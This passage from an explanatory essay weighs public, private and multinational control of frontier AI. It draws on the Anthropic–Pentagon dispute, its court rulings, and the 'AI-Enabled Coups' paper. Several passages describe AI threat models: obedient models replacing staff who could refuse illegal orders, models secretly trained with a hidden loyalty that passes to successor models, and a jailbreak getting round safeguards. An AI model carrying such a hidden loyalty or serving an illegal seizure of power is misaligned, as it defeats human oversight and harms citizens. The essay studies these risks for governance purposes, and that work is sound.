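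Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department installed it.

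The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
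| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier but had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The judges in Washington instead held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's good intentions were irrelevant. The department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one in training. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

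On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by the start of December. One designation had been struck down by then, but the other still kept Claude out of the department's supply chain.

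### The same leverage for a different purpose

The contract alone gave the department little leverage. It was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Anthropic later earned $17 billion in a single quarter. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

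Hegseth had used much the same method as NIH. A university that breaks the biosafety guidelines on one project risks losing its grants for others, and a company that refused one contract term now risked losing its business with every military contractor. The method would work equally well for making laboratories adopt precautions, which is NIH's purpose, or for removing restrictions, which was Hegseth's.

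The administration's aim was closer to safety when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. According to Masnick (2026) on the blog Techdirt, it was responding to a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had reported to the government. Within four months, the administration had penalised Anthropic both for restricting its models too much and for not securing them well enough.

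If Claude had belonged to a public laboratory, Hegseth would not have needed a contract or a threat, because he or another official could have ordered the director to remove the restrictions and replaced a director who refused. Employees could have resigned, but if the work was secret, the public might never have learned why. Anthropic could refuse, explain itself in public and sue because it was a separate organisation with other customers. People who trust elected governments more than companies will see the public laboratory's obedience as an advantage, though it could be expected to obey the next government too.

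### Secrecy and public trust

Critics of concentrated power fear different dangers. Chessen and Martell are concerned about secrecy, arguing that democracy depends on spreading power widely and that a secret, military and centralised project would put it in the hands of a few people. They also expect such a project to make the public suspicious of AI in general. Nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, by their count, but it lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. People who distrust AI would be slower to use it and more likely to demand heavy regulation.

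The proposed alternative, an open civilian programme like Apollo, would address the complaint about secrecy. Journalists and members of Congress could ask what the project was building and what it cost. But officials would also have to be open about how they used the finished models, because people can't see a surveillance system searching their messages the way they could watch the Moon landing on television.

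### Control of information

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects to any form of public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and counts equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as "soft" nationalisation. He argues that in either case officials would decide which companies deserved support and which technical ideas to develop. He thinks the history of government control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech as well as to innovation. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

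David Sacks, who opposed Senator Sanders's plan for a public stake, has described a related fear of "Orwellian" AI that distorts its answers or rewrites history to suit the people in power. A government that controlled training could do this without overt censorship. Developers already adjust how their models answer political questions, and a small change could affect millions of conversations. Users would find it hard to notice a bias shared by every model available to them.

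This danger would be greatest under an exclusive project. If a competing public laboratory slanted its model, people could compare its answers with those of private models. Outsiders can also look for bias in an open model such as Apertus, because its charter and training methods are public.

Governments can still influence privately owned AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A company that wants those contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to agencies, and may find it cheaper to give everyone the same model. Officials could also use Thierer's preferred rules to apply political pressure if they had much discretion in enforcing them.

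### Small groups seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the most extreme danger, which is that a leader could use AI to seize or keep power illegally. Doing so has always required soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and police to arrest opponents, and any of them can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer willing people.

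An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing and thereby stopping it. The chance that all 20 obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

If obedient machines replaced 15 of them, it would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent.

People watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal might lead to many more. Replacing most of the staff would also remove that effect.

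Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that loyalty could pass to the successors the model helped build. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities that make a coup possible, such as highly effective hacking or strategic planning. An exclusive public project would come close to creating the third condition by design, because it would keep the most capable models in one place.

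Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for weapons that need no human operator or for automated surveillance. Such weapons take away a soldier's chance to refuse an order, and such surveillance can find opponents without thousands of informers. Hegseth did not ask for help with a coup, and militaries have ordinary reasons to want both technologies. But a public laboratory that supplied them would also supply much of what a later leader would need to stay in office illegally.

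### The reply from supporters of public AI

Leaving frontier AI to companies also concentrates power. The unelected heads of a few developers decide how their models behave. Davidson and colleagues include company leaders among those who might seize power, since they could plant a secret loyalty in a model before anyone else had seen it. Shareholders may be unable to restrain these leaders, given the special share that Anthropic's founders will own.

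Schneier and Sanders argue that good intentions have not protected the public from commercial pressure. They note that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and argue that both companies then came to serve investors. They expect democratic oversight to make the most important models more open and more responsive to the public. A public developer could refuse advertisers' money and train only on properly licensed data, and Congress could supervise it more strictly than venture capitalists have supervised private ones.

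A government also faces legal limits that a company does not. The First Amendment restricts censorship by the state but not by private businesses. Citizens can also request government records and vote out the people in charge. Anthropic benefited from these limits when Lin suspended the measures four weeks after Trump announced them. It would have had no comparable constitutional claim if a large private customer had told its suppliers to avoid Claude.

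These protections are weakest in military matters. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Voters can't punish a decision they don't know about, and elections come only every few years. Schneier and Sanders therefore have a good case for a public laboratory that publishes its work and has private competitors, but their reasons apply much less to a secret and exclusive one.

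### Control of the budget

Supporters of public AI rely heavily on legislators. Congress already oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development, according to Schneier and Sanders. It could fund a laboratory in yearly instalments and ban specific uses of the money, such as domestic surveillance. Because frontier training needs so much compute, a laboratory that lost its funding would soon fall behind.

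Congress can restrain a public AI laboratory by refusing to fund its work only if the laboratory has no other income. In 1984 Congress banned military and intelligence spending in support of the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Officials in the Reagan administration kept funding them with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. A laboratory that sold access to its models could likewise pay for work that Congress had refused to fund. Congress could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to hand its income to the treasury.

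Secrecy also weakens legislators' control of the budget. Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was. Legislators may also not want to use their power over funding. Members of the president's party often support the president, and cutting off a national AI programme would be unpopular if people thought China was about to overtake it.

### Votes for several countries

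A multinational project would stop one government from deciding alone. Its founders would have to choose how many votes each decision needed. In a project with nine members and one vote each, four worried members couldn't stop a large training run that needed five votes to start, but any three could stop one that needed seven. The founders could make it easier to pause a run than to start one by requiring seven votes to start but only three to pause.

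Three members could misuse that rule to delay the project while they secretly caught up. A majority could also agree to use the models against outsiders, or to help one another monitor their own citizens. Voting would protect people in member countries better from a single foreign government than from their own government.

The country that hosts the laboratory also has physical power over it. Its police could enter the site, and its government could threaten the staff or seize the machines, even if the treaty forbade it. To limit this power, members could place essential equipment in several countries, or divide the digital keys to the model weights so that no country could unlock them alone. Both measures would slow the laboratory's work, and they would not help once someone had made an unprotected copy of the weights.

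### Separate bodies for funding, building and regulating

A government could also divide the work among separate bodies, with one paying for the laboratory, another building the models, and a third deciding whether they were safe enough to use. The Atomic Energy Commission's record is a reason not to let one body both promote and regulate a technology. Schneier and Sanders's plan for public utilities to run the data centres would add another division, because someone else would control the computers the developers needed.

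Separate offices are less independent if one person can dismiss all their heads. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent agencies while their legal challenges continued, even though Congress had limited the grounds for removing them. A president with that power could replace regulators who objected to a training run. Letting Congress, the states or other countries appoint some of these officials would make this harder, although US constitutional law limits who may appoint officials with executive power.

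The separate bodies would also need their own technical help. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parts of government access to powerful AI, not only the executive. A court or a legislative committee could use such a model to examine the laboratory's records. But if the laboratory supplied the model, its staff could have given it a hidden loyalty. Outside auditors would have to check the training process as well as the finished model.

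### Limits on military use

An AI laboratory's charter could bar military work, as CERN's convention does. Its founders would have to define military work more carefully than CERN's did, because a model that finds software flaws can help both a hospital and an army. They might forbid particular uses instead, as Anthropic did, or require a human to approve any attack on a person.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce without access to the users' records, which Anthropic did not have. Developers could train a model to refuse forbidden requests, but whoever controlled the weights could retrain it. The voluntary commitments in the White House Accord would not help, since they concern how companies develop models, not how officials use them.

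An act of Congress would be a stronger limit than a supplier's contract. If Congress clearly banned AI surveillance of Americans, the phrase "all lawful uses" would no longer include it, and no company would have to defend the restriction alone. But officials can interpret laws in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law on business records, with the approval of a court that met in private. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. To catch a similar abuse sooner, legislators would need the power to inspect how the military used the laboratory's models, and permission to tell the public when they found a violation.

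### Intelsat and the sharing of benefits

The satellite consortium Intelsat suggests how a powerful country might share a new technology while initially keeping control of it. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to provide international telephone and television links. Forethought has proposed Intelsat as a model for governing AGI.

Each member invested in the satellites and had votes in proportion to its investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, began with 61 percent of the votes and managed the system. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, so Comsat needed 73.5 percent and could not make them without support from other members. Nobody could outvote Comsat, however, because the other members together held only 39 percent.

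New Intelsat agreements, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40 percent. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries made more calls. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and Intelsat charged them all the same price for the same service. It became a private company in 2001.

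An AI project could copy Intelsat's gradual transfer of votes and its equal prices. Countries that expected a fair share of the benefits would have less reason to build a rival or sabotage the project. The United States persuaded many countries to join Intelsat, which it dominated at first, although the Soviet Union helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

Sharing AI would be riskier than sharing satellites, because a very capable model might help a country design a weapon, which a rented telephone circuit could not do. The project could instead offer members weaker models or a share of its profits, but they would then have to trust the countries that controlled the strongest models to keep paying.

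Intelsat's members also had more leverage than an AI project's members might. A satellite call from New York to Lagos needs a ground station in Nigeria, so the United States could not provide a worldwide service without other countries. A laboratory with its own chips and electricity could sell to its richest customers and ignore everyone else. Members that supplied something essential would have more leverage, as the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips. Poorer countries with nothing comparable to withhold would depend on the treaty and the goodwill of the governments that ran the laboratory.
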